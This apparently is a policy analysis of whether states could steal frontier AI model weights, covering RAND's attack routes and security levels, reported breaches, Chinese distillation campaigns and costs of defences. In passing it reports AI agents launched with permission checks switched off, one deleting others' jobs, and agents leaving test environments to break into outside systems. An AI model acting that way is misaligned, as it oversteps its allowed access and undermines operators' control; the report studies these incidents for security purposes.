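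A decision in June 2026 showed American allies how concentrated power over AI already is. The US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign customers from American ones, so it temporarily switched both models off worldwide, cutting off allied governments and firms. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this gives other states a reason to build their own AI, although few can afford to compete at the frontier. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems.

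Secrecy could also speed up the race between those two by alarming rivals, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned. During the Cold War, governments reduced such fears by telling each other about their forces and inspecting each other's. Inspectors could measure neutrons to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable check for AI. They recommend openness about military AI research as a first step, and accept that it may be too early for a treaty.

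Openness has a drawback too, because published techniques help rivals directly. A state that sees less of its rival's work may learn more slowly but try harder, and there is no good evidence on which effect would be larger.

### The factual questions in dispute

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much secrecy a democracy should accept. But much of it turns on matters of fact:

1. Could a state steal a leading model's weights today? If companies can already stop most state attacks, the matter is less urgent than Aschenbrenner believes.
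2. How much could a rival get without the weights, through distillation, open-weight models and its own research? The more it could get, the less a theft would add.
3. Can security measures stop a determined state, and what do they cost? Expensive protection that fails would be the worst result.
4. Could an army use what it had stolen before the model went out of date?
5. Could stolen AI reach nuclear command, and would it be any more dangerous there than AI that a state had built or bought?
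6. How seriously do governments treat the danger? Officials see secret intelligence about thefts, so what they do may be a clue to what the public evidence leaves out.

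## Whether a state could steal a leading model's weights today

Nobody has publicly caught a state with the stolen weights of a frontier model, but a major state that made the theft a top priority could probably succeed. Such a state would have many possible ways in, and security reviewers reportedly do not think OpenAI or Anthropic could reliably keep it out.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

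The 2024 RAND study lists 38 ways someone might steal model weights. It includes a method only if there is a documented case of its use or several experts backed it. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, though not necessarily against AI companies.

| Kind of route | Number | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw in software that the company has not updated |
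| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access controls | 4 | Planting a weakness in the encryption that a login system relies on |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding an extra copy of the weights on a less secure computer |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Exploiting a flaw in the specialised software that runs models |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up the signals that a computer gives off |
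| Physical access | 7 | Hiding a small device in an office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Breaking into a supplier whose software the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

The AI-specific group includes distillation, although it leaves the stored weights untouched.

RAND asked experts to score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). When it announced the study, RAND (2024) gave the example of an amateur who might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the specialised AI software, compared with more than 80% for the most capable state.

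RAND generally recommends each defence from the lowest security level at which attackers could breach a company that lacks it, so its recommendations roughly indicate who could use the other routes. Measures against weak passwords and out-of-date software begin at SL1, since even amateurs (OC1) can exploit those. Checks on suppliers' security and on stray copies of the weights begin at SL2, against professional hackers (OC2). Programmes to detect disloyal employees and sweeps for hidden devices begin at SL3, because OC3 includes insiders and industrial spies. Protection against eavesdropping on a computer's signals begins only at SL4, where the attackers are intelligence agencies.

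Two of the categories are harder to place because each covers a wide range of attacks. Many hackers could exploit an ordinary bug in a login system, but realistically only a state could plant a weakness in a widely used encryption product. The physical routes range from getting at an employee's device away from the office to a military takeover.

Only eight of the 38 routes are probably open to states but closed to everyone below OC4. States can also use any route open to a lower class, because RAND defines each class as able to do everything the classes below it can. An intelligence service can therefore start with an old password or a bribed contractor and save its rarest methods for when it needs them.

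RAND's scores estimate the chance that a single operation could carry out one step towards the weights, against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. They are not the odds of a successful theft, which would usually need several steps. If a theft needed three steps and a state had an 80% chance at each, one operation would succeed about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), but four attempts would give the state a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

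That calculation assumes the company learns nothing from the failed attempts, and OpenAI and Anthropic are much better protected than an average company was in 2024. But a state can try more than four times. American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to documents that RAND cites.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, and they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. They disagreed much more about spies, suppliers and physical break-ins, and about what the most capable states can do, which is the most important question here. Most agreed that nobody really knew about the AI-specific routes.

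RAND had reasons to think its estimates were too low. Security analysts often judge a system by how much it would cost to break into, say $500,000 for a new flaw in a web browser. A state that already has a stock of flaws and a staff of hackers can reuse them, so each additional target costs it far less. States have also developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

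The estimates are also more than two years old, and attackers now have AI to help them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, describes attackers who work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. A smaller team can therefore probably carry out some operations that required a large one in 2024. Defenders use AI too, and it isn't clear who has gained more.

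### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her as adding that this is well below what a company needs against a state as capable as China.

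A state could probably get past a company's defenses whether they were at SL3 or just below it. The difference matters more for stopping insiders and criminals, since a company that falls just short might fail to stop some of them.

Mehta also quotes Anne Neuberger, who has run intelligence operations at the National Security Agency and served as a US deputy national security adviser. Neuberger thinks the companies "could do a lot more" and that the government should require them to. RAND thanked Neuberger, among other experts, for helping with the 2024 study.

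Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that news outlets carried. According to Protothema, OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that advanced state-backed threats called for more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required companies and governments to work together.

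Anthropic also told the newspaper that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. A company with commercial rivals would be unlikely to accept such a delay if it thought its defences were good enough.

OpenAI began tightening its security rules in the summer of 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. By mid-2025 it kept much of its technology on isolated computers and required fingerprint scans for some rooms, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel, which summarised an earlier Financial Times report. If the December rating is right, OpenAI was still not clearly past SL3 after more than two years of this work.

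Anthropic's main security push came in April 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's exposure had been growing faster than its defences, and that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights.

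Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, has an appendix on the security of its model weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document by the security blog ai.rud.is, the protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that string together several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently protect against such insiders and states.

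This admission fits the reported rating well. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as criminals, so a company that does not claim to stop the most skilled insiders would fall slightly short of it. The admission is also against the company's own interest, which makes it more credible than a reassurance would be. Anthropic says only that it cannot promise to stop a state attack, which doesn't mean that every such attack would succeed.

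Anthropic expects the problem to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computers from outside providers, some of which are more careful than others. Attackers are improving faster than defences. And as the company checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The way the company sells its models illustrates the first of those reasons. According to the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), customers could reach Claude directly through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A version for national security work ran on Amazon's classified clouds. A thief who cannot get into Anthropic's own systems might have more success getting into a partner's.

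Outsiders cannot check all of this. The August report lists ten security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to weights and limiting how much data can leave the network. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. That is sensible if the caveats would help a thief, but it leaves the public with little idea of how well the controls work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company needs to "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in several areas, including the prevention of theft.

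### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories

The reported ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can keep out a state using its best methods, which would include Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. But Anthropic has limited knowledge of its rivals' defences, and it benefits if people believe that no rival is better protected. Google DeepMind rated itself at level 0 in 2024, which Aschenbrenner criticised, but it used its own scale.

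Anthropic may look worse than its rivals only because it publishes more. It disclosed several failures in the August report partly to get other developers to look for the same ones. No rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Theft is hardly an issue for many Chinese models, because anyone can download them. Moonshot and DeepSeek, for example, have published the weights of leading models, so there is no point in guarding particular copies. Models that a Chinese laboratory has not yet released, or plans to keep closed, are still worth stealing.

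Those laboratories also have to consider whether their own government might take their weights. RAND's estimates assume a covert foreign spy, and RAND warns that companies will find weights much harder to protect where the intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. If the Chinese authorities wanted the weights of a Chinese model, its developer could probably do little to stop them. The Chinese armed forces might then get a domestic model without theft, though they would still have to get an American one from abroad.

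### Breaches that stopped short of the weights

Intruders have got into leading AI companies several times without reaching a finished frontier model's weights.

In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been taken and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

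The hacker took information that counts as algorithmic insights rather than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of these insights.

In the 2026 breach at Anthropic, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used the key to send requests to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that the contractors did not take any weights, reach customers' data or breach the company's core networks.

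Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about the misuse, but it learned of it from an outsider's tip in April. It could shut off the access because the model was still on computers it controlled, which would not have been true of stolen weights.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, described what may be the same episode. A group that included an Anthropic contractor guessed where Mythos Preview was located, using information about the company's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps to train AI. If that account is right, the group reached the model by combining weaknesses at two outside firms, without defeating the defences around Anthropic's own network.

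Contractors were another weak point. Roughly 50,000 people working for outside vendors had access to Anthropic's platforms for human feedback, where people converse with models and rate their answers. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 a hostile actor could probably have got hired at one of the vendors, which is one of the routes on RAND's list. The job would have let a spy talk to a model but not access its weights, though it would have been a first step toward them.

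Paid researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI also got into some of OpenAI's systems in under three days, using less than $3,000 of computing, though they did not reach any weights. A leading intelligence agency could spend thousands of times as much and keep trying for years. AI agents have also left test environments, and Anthropic did not discover that its own agents had broken into outside systems until a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look.

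These cases give the companies some comfort. The intruders reached messages, a key and outer systems but did not take the weights, as should happen if a company guards its weights more closely than the rest of its network. But none of the intruders is known to have been a state trying to steal weights. The closest anyone is publicly known to have come to stealing weights is the October breach at Fireworks AI, where criminals seeking money reached customers' unfinished weights. The known breaches therefore show that intruders can get through the outer defences, but give little evidence of how well the inner ones would hold up against a state.

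### A theft that nobody notices

Breaches become public when the intruder is careless, somebody talks, or the victim discloses them. A state that stole weights would want to avoid all three. Nothing would be missing from the company's systems, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

An accident at Anthropic shows how much difference that makes. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources, and the employee's use of AI was neither logged nor covered by the automatic monitoring. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted many other jobs running on those computers. The company found out because of that deletion, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but there is no monitoring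 record to confirm this. If the agent had only copied files, the company might never have known.

Logs can also fail. For eleven months, a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use switched off the filters that should have stopped its contractors from getting help with biological weapons. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. When Anthropic later searched the saved conversations, it found no clear misuse, but it concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The failure did not involve model weights, but a company that can miss a gap this large for so long could also miss a stealthy intruder.

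A company that discovered a theft might not announce it. OpenAI did not tell the public about the 2023 intrusion, even though it considered that one fairly harmless. The loss of a leading model would alarm investors and customers much more. A government that learned of the theft through its own spies would have another reason to stay silent, since an announcement could reveal how it knew.

The lack of public reports of a theft is more reassuring if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose someone put the chance that a state had already stolen a frontier model at 30% before considering the lack of reports. If four out of five such thefts would have become public by now, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 8%. If only one in five would have, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. The 30% is arbitrary, but the comparison holds for other starting points. Experts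 told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks never become public, which is closer to the second case.

However, the size of the weights may make their theft more likely to be discovered than most espionage. Nobody outside the companies can say how much more likely.

### What evidence would settle it

A stolen copy would be the best proof of theft, because the owner could compare its weights with the original's. A criminal charge backed by technical evidence or a public statement by the company or its government would also be persuasive. A Chinese model that suddenly performed as well as an American one would not be enough, because distillation, good research or ordinary hiring could also explain it.

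Showing that a state could not steal the weights is harder. The most useful evidence would come from a realistic trial. A company would let a team with the skills of a leading intelligence agency spend months trying to reach its weights, and an independent body would publish the result. RAND recommends a similar exercise from SL3 upwards, by an elite, well-funded outside team that can see the company's code and also tests what an insider could do.

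Anthropic has allowed a much smaller trial. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI. The tester found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic's own staff had missed, and the company has since fixed some of them. The trial did not target the model weights.

If a hired team with state-level skills reached the weights, that would show that a state could steal them from that company at that time. If the team failed, that would show only that the defences could stop a team of that skill working within the limits set by the law and the company. A foreign service could also use blackmail or threats, which a hired team could not. Either result would go out of date as the company added data centres, suppliers and staff.

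Without such a trial, finding out could take years, as it did with the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs did not confess to spying until January 1950, five months after the Soviets tested their copy of the bomb.

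## How much can be taken without the weights

A rival without access to a model's weights can still learn from the company's employees or from the model's answers. Both have happened. Courts and companies have measured how much was taken, but it is much harder to find out how much the rivals gained.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). At his trial, prosecutors instead cited more than 500 files (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*) and more than 2,000 pages (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*).

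The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models. Some covered the design of its Tensor Processing Units, AI chips Google develops itself. Others covered the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, and a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines.

Ding's job gave him access to the files, so he did not have to hack anything. Google monitored some transfers out of its network. Ding copied the text into a note-taking app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

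Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a start-up in Beijing, wrote to him about a job as its chief technology officer, paying about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. That November he circulated a document about Google's platform of ten thousand AI chips, containing the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

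Google nearly missed the theft. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files while he was in China, and the company noticed within a week. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. On 29 December security staff received a tip about his business in Beijing, according to The Wire China. They searched his older activity only after this tip, and found the earlier uploads, the first of which had been in Google's logs for 19 months. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

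In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. That crime requires intending to benefit a foreign state or knowing that the theft will do so, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on the espionage counts because prosecutors had proved neither. The judge found no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, only that he later "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

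The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to about a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to him, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Unless the appeal succeeds, the case should count as a proven theft by an entrepreneur, not as a proven operation by the Chinese state.

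The case is also weak evidence that stolen files help a rival. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports his lawyer's argument that Ding "never actually did" the things he had planned, and his defence team says Zhisuan is defunct. A better-funded recipient might have done more. But chip designs are useful only to someone who can have the chips made, and American export controls restrict China's access to the equipment for that. The software is easier to reuse, though Google's engineers wrote it for the company's own machines. A company with thousands of chips of another make could still learn from it how to keep them all busy. That would help it make models, but it would still have to train them itself.

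Google limited access to these files to employees who needed them, including Ding. It logged what he did, but nobody checked the right logs for a year and a half.

### How adversarial distillation works

A distiller needs only access to the company's model, not a job there, and uses the model's answers to train another model. Developers train a large model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, developers refine it, partly by having it imitate excellent solutions and partly by rewarding it when it solves hard problems by itself.

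CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways a developer could use a stronger model's answers in this process, for example to make its own model better at repairing software.

1. It asks the stronger model to invent thousands of faulty programs and to repair them. Such material is called synthetic data, and developers want it because the internet holds only so much good text.
2. It gets the stronger model to reveal how it worked out each repair. Models that reason write out a chain of intermediate steps, and a weaker model can learn to imitate the steps as well as the result. Many American companies hide these steps for that reason, so the copier has to trick the model into showing them.
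3. It has the stronger model clean the collection by throwing out duplicates, errors and repairs with subtly faulty reasoning.
4. It lets its own model attempt new repairs and has the stronger model grade them. The grades determine which attempts the developer rewards.

CNAS argues that the gains compound because a model that starts out better can solve more of the practice problems, and so learns from harder ones. The developer can then use the improved model's output in the next round of pre-training.

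Some answers are hard to grade, which weakens the Zyphra developer's earlier argument that another company's answers are little use once a model is learning from problems that a computer can check. The argument holds for sums, which are trivial to check. But when a model translates a large program into another programming language, somebody has to judge whether every connected feature still works, and CNAS points out that this takes a very capable grader. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to judge its models' outputs and to filter its training data.

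Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, went beyond distillation and also used Claude to help build the practice environments in which its own models learn and to research new architectures. A customer with a legitimate account could use Claude for much the same work, so this kind of gain is especially hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. Chinese developers mostly reach it through proxy services known as transfer stations, which open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen access keys. When Anthropic closes one account, another takes its place. CNAS mentions one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

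Some companies get a model's answers without asking the questions themselves. Proxy services often save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. The Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts for training. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up its own proxy service behind a shell company, and Anthropic believes it did so to collect conversations.

### The scale of the copying

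In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Lawfare, the three together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported a separate campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract its Gemini model's reasoning.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, estimated that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Divided equally, that would give each company between 50 billion and 133 billion tokens, roughly 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1. CNAS makes the same comparison but exaggerates when it concludes that each company's share was larger "by orders of magnitude". Each share would still be a great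 deal of material, and the companies could choose it to fill particular gaps in their models.

Anthropic's September report contained much larger numbers. The daily averages in this table are its totals divided by the number of days in each period, counting all of May, June and July for the first two companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
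| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Anthropic calls Alibaba's campaign the largest it has measured. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered, and the operators used the results to train three versions of Qwen. After Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second.

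The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean material it had already extracted. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. The two companies kept at least part of this traffic for training, but some of it may only have served customers. The figures also do not prove that copying grew twelvefold between February and September, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

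The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, although it attributes the campaigns with high confidence and gives a lot of detail. The US government has since made similar accusations. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published advisory AA26-251A, the government's most detailed public account so far, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the campaigns went back to at least late 2024.

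The agencies also alleged that Moonshot copied 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, for its Kimi K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said DeepSeek copied versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. DeepSeek is famous partly for a reported training cost of only $5.6 million, but the agencies object that this figure leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

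The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, is different from direction by the government. They also called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The volume of requests shows that the companies valued the answers, but not how much of their progress came from them. Johnston and Zegart's study of DeepSeek's researchers suggests that much of that progress had other sources.

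Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment. In April the embassy had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. China's commerce ministry responded to the sanctions in the Ding case by attributing the country's progress to long-term research and investment.

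A stronger defence is that distillation is normal. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI sells tools that let customers do it, and the Allen Institute used the technique for its open model Olmo 3. CyberScoop adds that writers, artists and publishers are suing American AI companies themselves for allegedly training on their work illegally. CNAS also defines adversarial distillation as copying that serves a foreign adversary, so the same copying by an American start-up would fall outside its definition.

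The defence holds against any claim that training on another model's answers is theft in itself, but it doesn't cover stolen payment cards, false identities or passing customers' private data to a competitor without telling the customers. The American agencies acknowledge that distillation has legitimate uses, and base their complaint on how the companies got access and how much they took.

### Why the gain is so hard to measure

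The obvious way to measure how much distillation helps would be to train the same Chinese model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it, and compare the results.

Nobody outside the Chinese companies can measure how much distillation improved their models. CNAS says an analyst would need the developer's model before distillation, its private training data, and the distilled material, which is scattered among several American providers. Even if an analyst had all three, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at today's prices, and Epoch AI projects more than $1 billion by 2027. The answer might also go out of date quickly. Developers mainly collected reasoning in the early campaigns, but now they also use American models as graders. A grader might help a little with a problem that takes 10,000 tokens to solve and far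 more with one that takes 10 million.

Comparing finished models also does not establish how much distillation contributed. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this pattern if programming skill is easier to copy than general reasoning. But the same scores could also result if a developer with few chips devoted them to programming because customers pay for it.

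There is little direct evidence of how much distillation improves a model. According to CNAS, Epoch AI made limited measurements on distilled models that anyone can download and found that distillation meaningfully improved their scores on specific tests. These results show that distillation can work, but they are weak evidence of how much it helps a leading Chinese model, whose developer has already improved it in many other ways.

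Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved programming, reasoning and work as an agent, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also says a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities from conversations that had little to do with either subject, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. If that holds generally, a company cannot keep its model's dangerous skills from being copied just by having the model refuse dangerous questions. Anthropic does not quantify the effect in its account of the campaigns, and it has a commercial interest in tighter rules against copying.

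CNAS also reasons from the behaviour of the Chinese companies, which compete fiercely and went to great trouble to get these answers. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. CNAS argues that the companies would be making a remarkable mistake if all this effort were not helping them. That is a good reason to believe they gained something, but it doesn't show how much. Answers obtained with stolen cards and access keys are cheap, and a developer might collect them even for a modest improvement.

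CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts". It also notes that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is less developed than that of the United States, which would give Chinese developers more reason to take that data from American models. Together, the evidence makes it likely that distillation has noticeably helped several Chinese companies, but it doesn't support any particular estimate in months.

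### What stealing the weights would still add

How far open-weight models trail closed ones gives a rough idea of what anyone can get without stealing. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

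These figures reflect everything the developers of open models have, including talent and chips as well as anything they copied. If American companies blocked all distillation of their models, the gap would probably widen, but nobody knows by how much. The two estimates also come from different tests and different months, so the lag in hacking skills may not be exactly twice the lag in other skills.

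Hacking skills may lag, however, because closed models have extra safeguards in that area, which make copying harder. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu eventually gave up and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose protections Zhipu's staff thought weaker. Those safeguards would not hinder a thief who had the weights.

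For most purposes, stealing a model that is already on sale would put a state about three months ahead of the models it could download. An army that took a year to build the model into its systems would gain little from that lead. A lead of half a year would matter more to an intelligence service that wants to break into networks, since it could find flaws that defenders with weaker models had not yet discovered.

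Escaping safeguards is not by itself a strong reason to steal weights, because users of open-weight models can already do so, and Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models distilled from it. Secrecy is a better reason, because distillation can expose the copier. Moonshot sent Anthropic internal code and working passwords from major Chinese companies when it passed customers' requests to Claude. A state running stolen weights on its own computers would not send any data to the developer.

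The difference is largest for models that are not on general sale. A distiller has to be able to query a model, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Restricting access makes distillation harder, but it can fail, as it did when contractors reached Mythos Preview. Raschka's three-month gap also excludes these models, because he compared open models only with closed ones that the public can use. If a company keeps a much stronger model for its own research, that model's lead over the best open model could be far greater than three months, and a rival that wanted it would have to steal it.

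## Whether security measures can stop it, and what they cost

A company that adopted every measure experts recommend could probably keep out criminals, disloyal employees and many state hackers. Nobody has shown that a company could stop a major state that made the theft a top priority. Trying to do so would force AI companies to give up much of their speed and openness.

### What each defence blocks

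A thief can copy weights from any machine that holds them, so defenders start by reducing the number of copies. At SL2, RAND wants companies to store weights on servers instead of laptops and to track every copy. At SL3 and above, researchers cannot make extra copies, and the weights are kept in a few central stores on dedicated machines.

The next step is to reduce the number of people with access. RAND's example for SL3 allows 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network and 100 to run their own programs on them under strict output limits. In Sella Nevo's example, each employee has a 2% chance of stealing, so cutting the number of employees with access from 50 to 20 would lower the chance of at least one thief from about 64% to about 33%. If every copy also needs two people's approval, a theft requires two thieves who find each other, and the chance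 that the 20 include at least two is about 6%.

A hardened interface protects a model's weights even from people who are allowed to use them. It lets researchers send the model questions or adjust its training, but not read the weights. Such an interface is hard to design because functions that seem harmless can expose the weights. For example, a program could copy all of them by repeatedly calling a function that reads out a single weight.

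Encryption protects stored weights, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine can read them then. Confidential computing closes this gap by making the weights readable only inside a sealed area of the chip, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many things but overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step. In 2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use on AI chips.

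The table shows what RAND adds at each level. A company at SL4 also needs everything in the SL3 column, and a company at SL5 needs everything in all three columns.

| What it blocks | New at SL3 | New at SL4 | New at SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from a stray copy | A few central stores on dedicated machines | Stores physically separate from other systems | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that cannot release weights |
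| A disloyal employee | Limits on access, two people to approve sensitive code, screening every six months | At least 24 hours' delay before sensitive code changes take effect | Nobody works with the system alone |
| Reading the weights in use | Hardened software interfaces | Confidential computing and single-purpose hardware at every connection | Formal proof that key hardware works as designed |
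| A slow leak | Output limits on some interfaces | Hardware limits on all outgoing traffic | No more than 50 gigabytes a month out of the isolated network by any route |
| Sabotaged equipment | Reputable suppliers | Audits of the code inside the hardware | Equipment made in-house or vetted by extremely reliable sources |
| Physical intrusion | Two locked doors or checkpoints, regular sweeps | No phones or other devices near the weights | Armed guards and weekly inspections |
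| A failure in one defence | Two independent layers | Four independent layers | Eight independent layers |

The last row matters most against states, which often know of software flaws that the defender does not. RAND counts a layer as independent only if it should hold even when all the others have failed. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25% with two independent layers, about 6% with four and about 0.4% with eight. The attacker's chances would be higher than this if several layers could be defeated at once, for example through a single bribed administrator or a shared supplier.

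Experts mostly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### How long a leak would take

A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of a model's weights because the weights are so large. If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and stores each in two bytes, the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. With a cap of 20 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 100 days to get them out. Compressing the weights tenfold first would cut that to 10 days.

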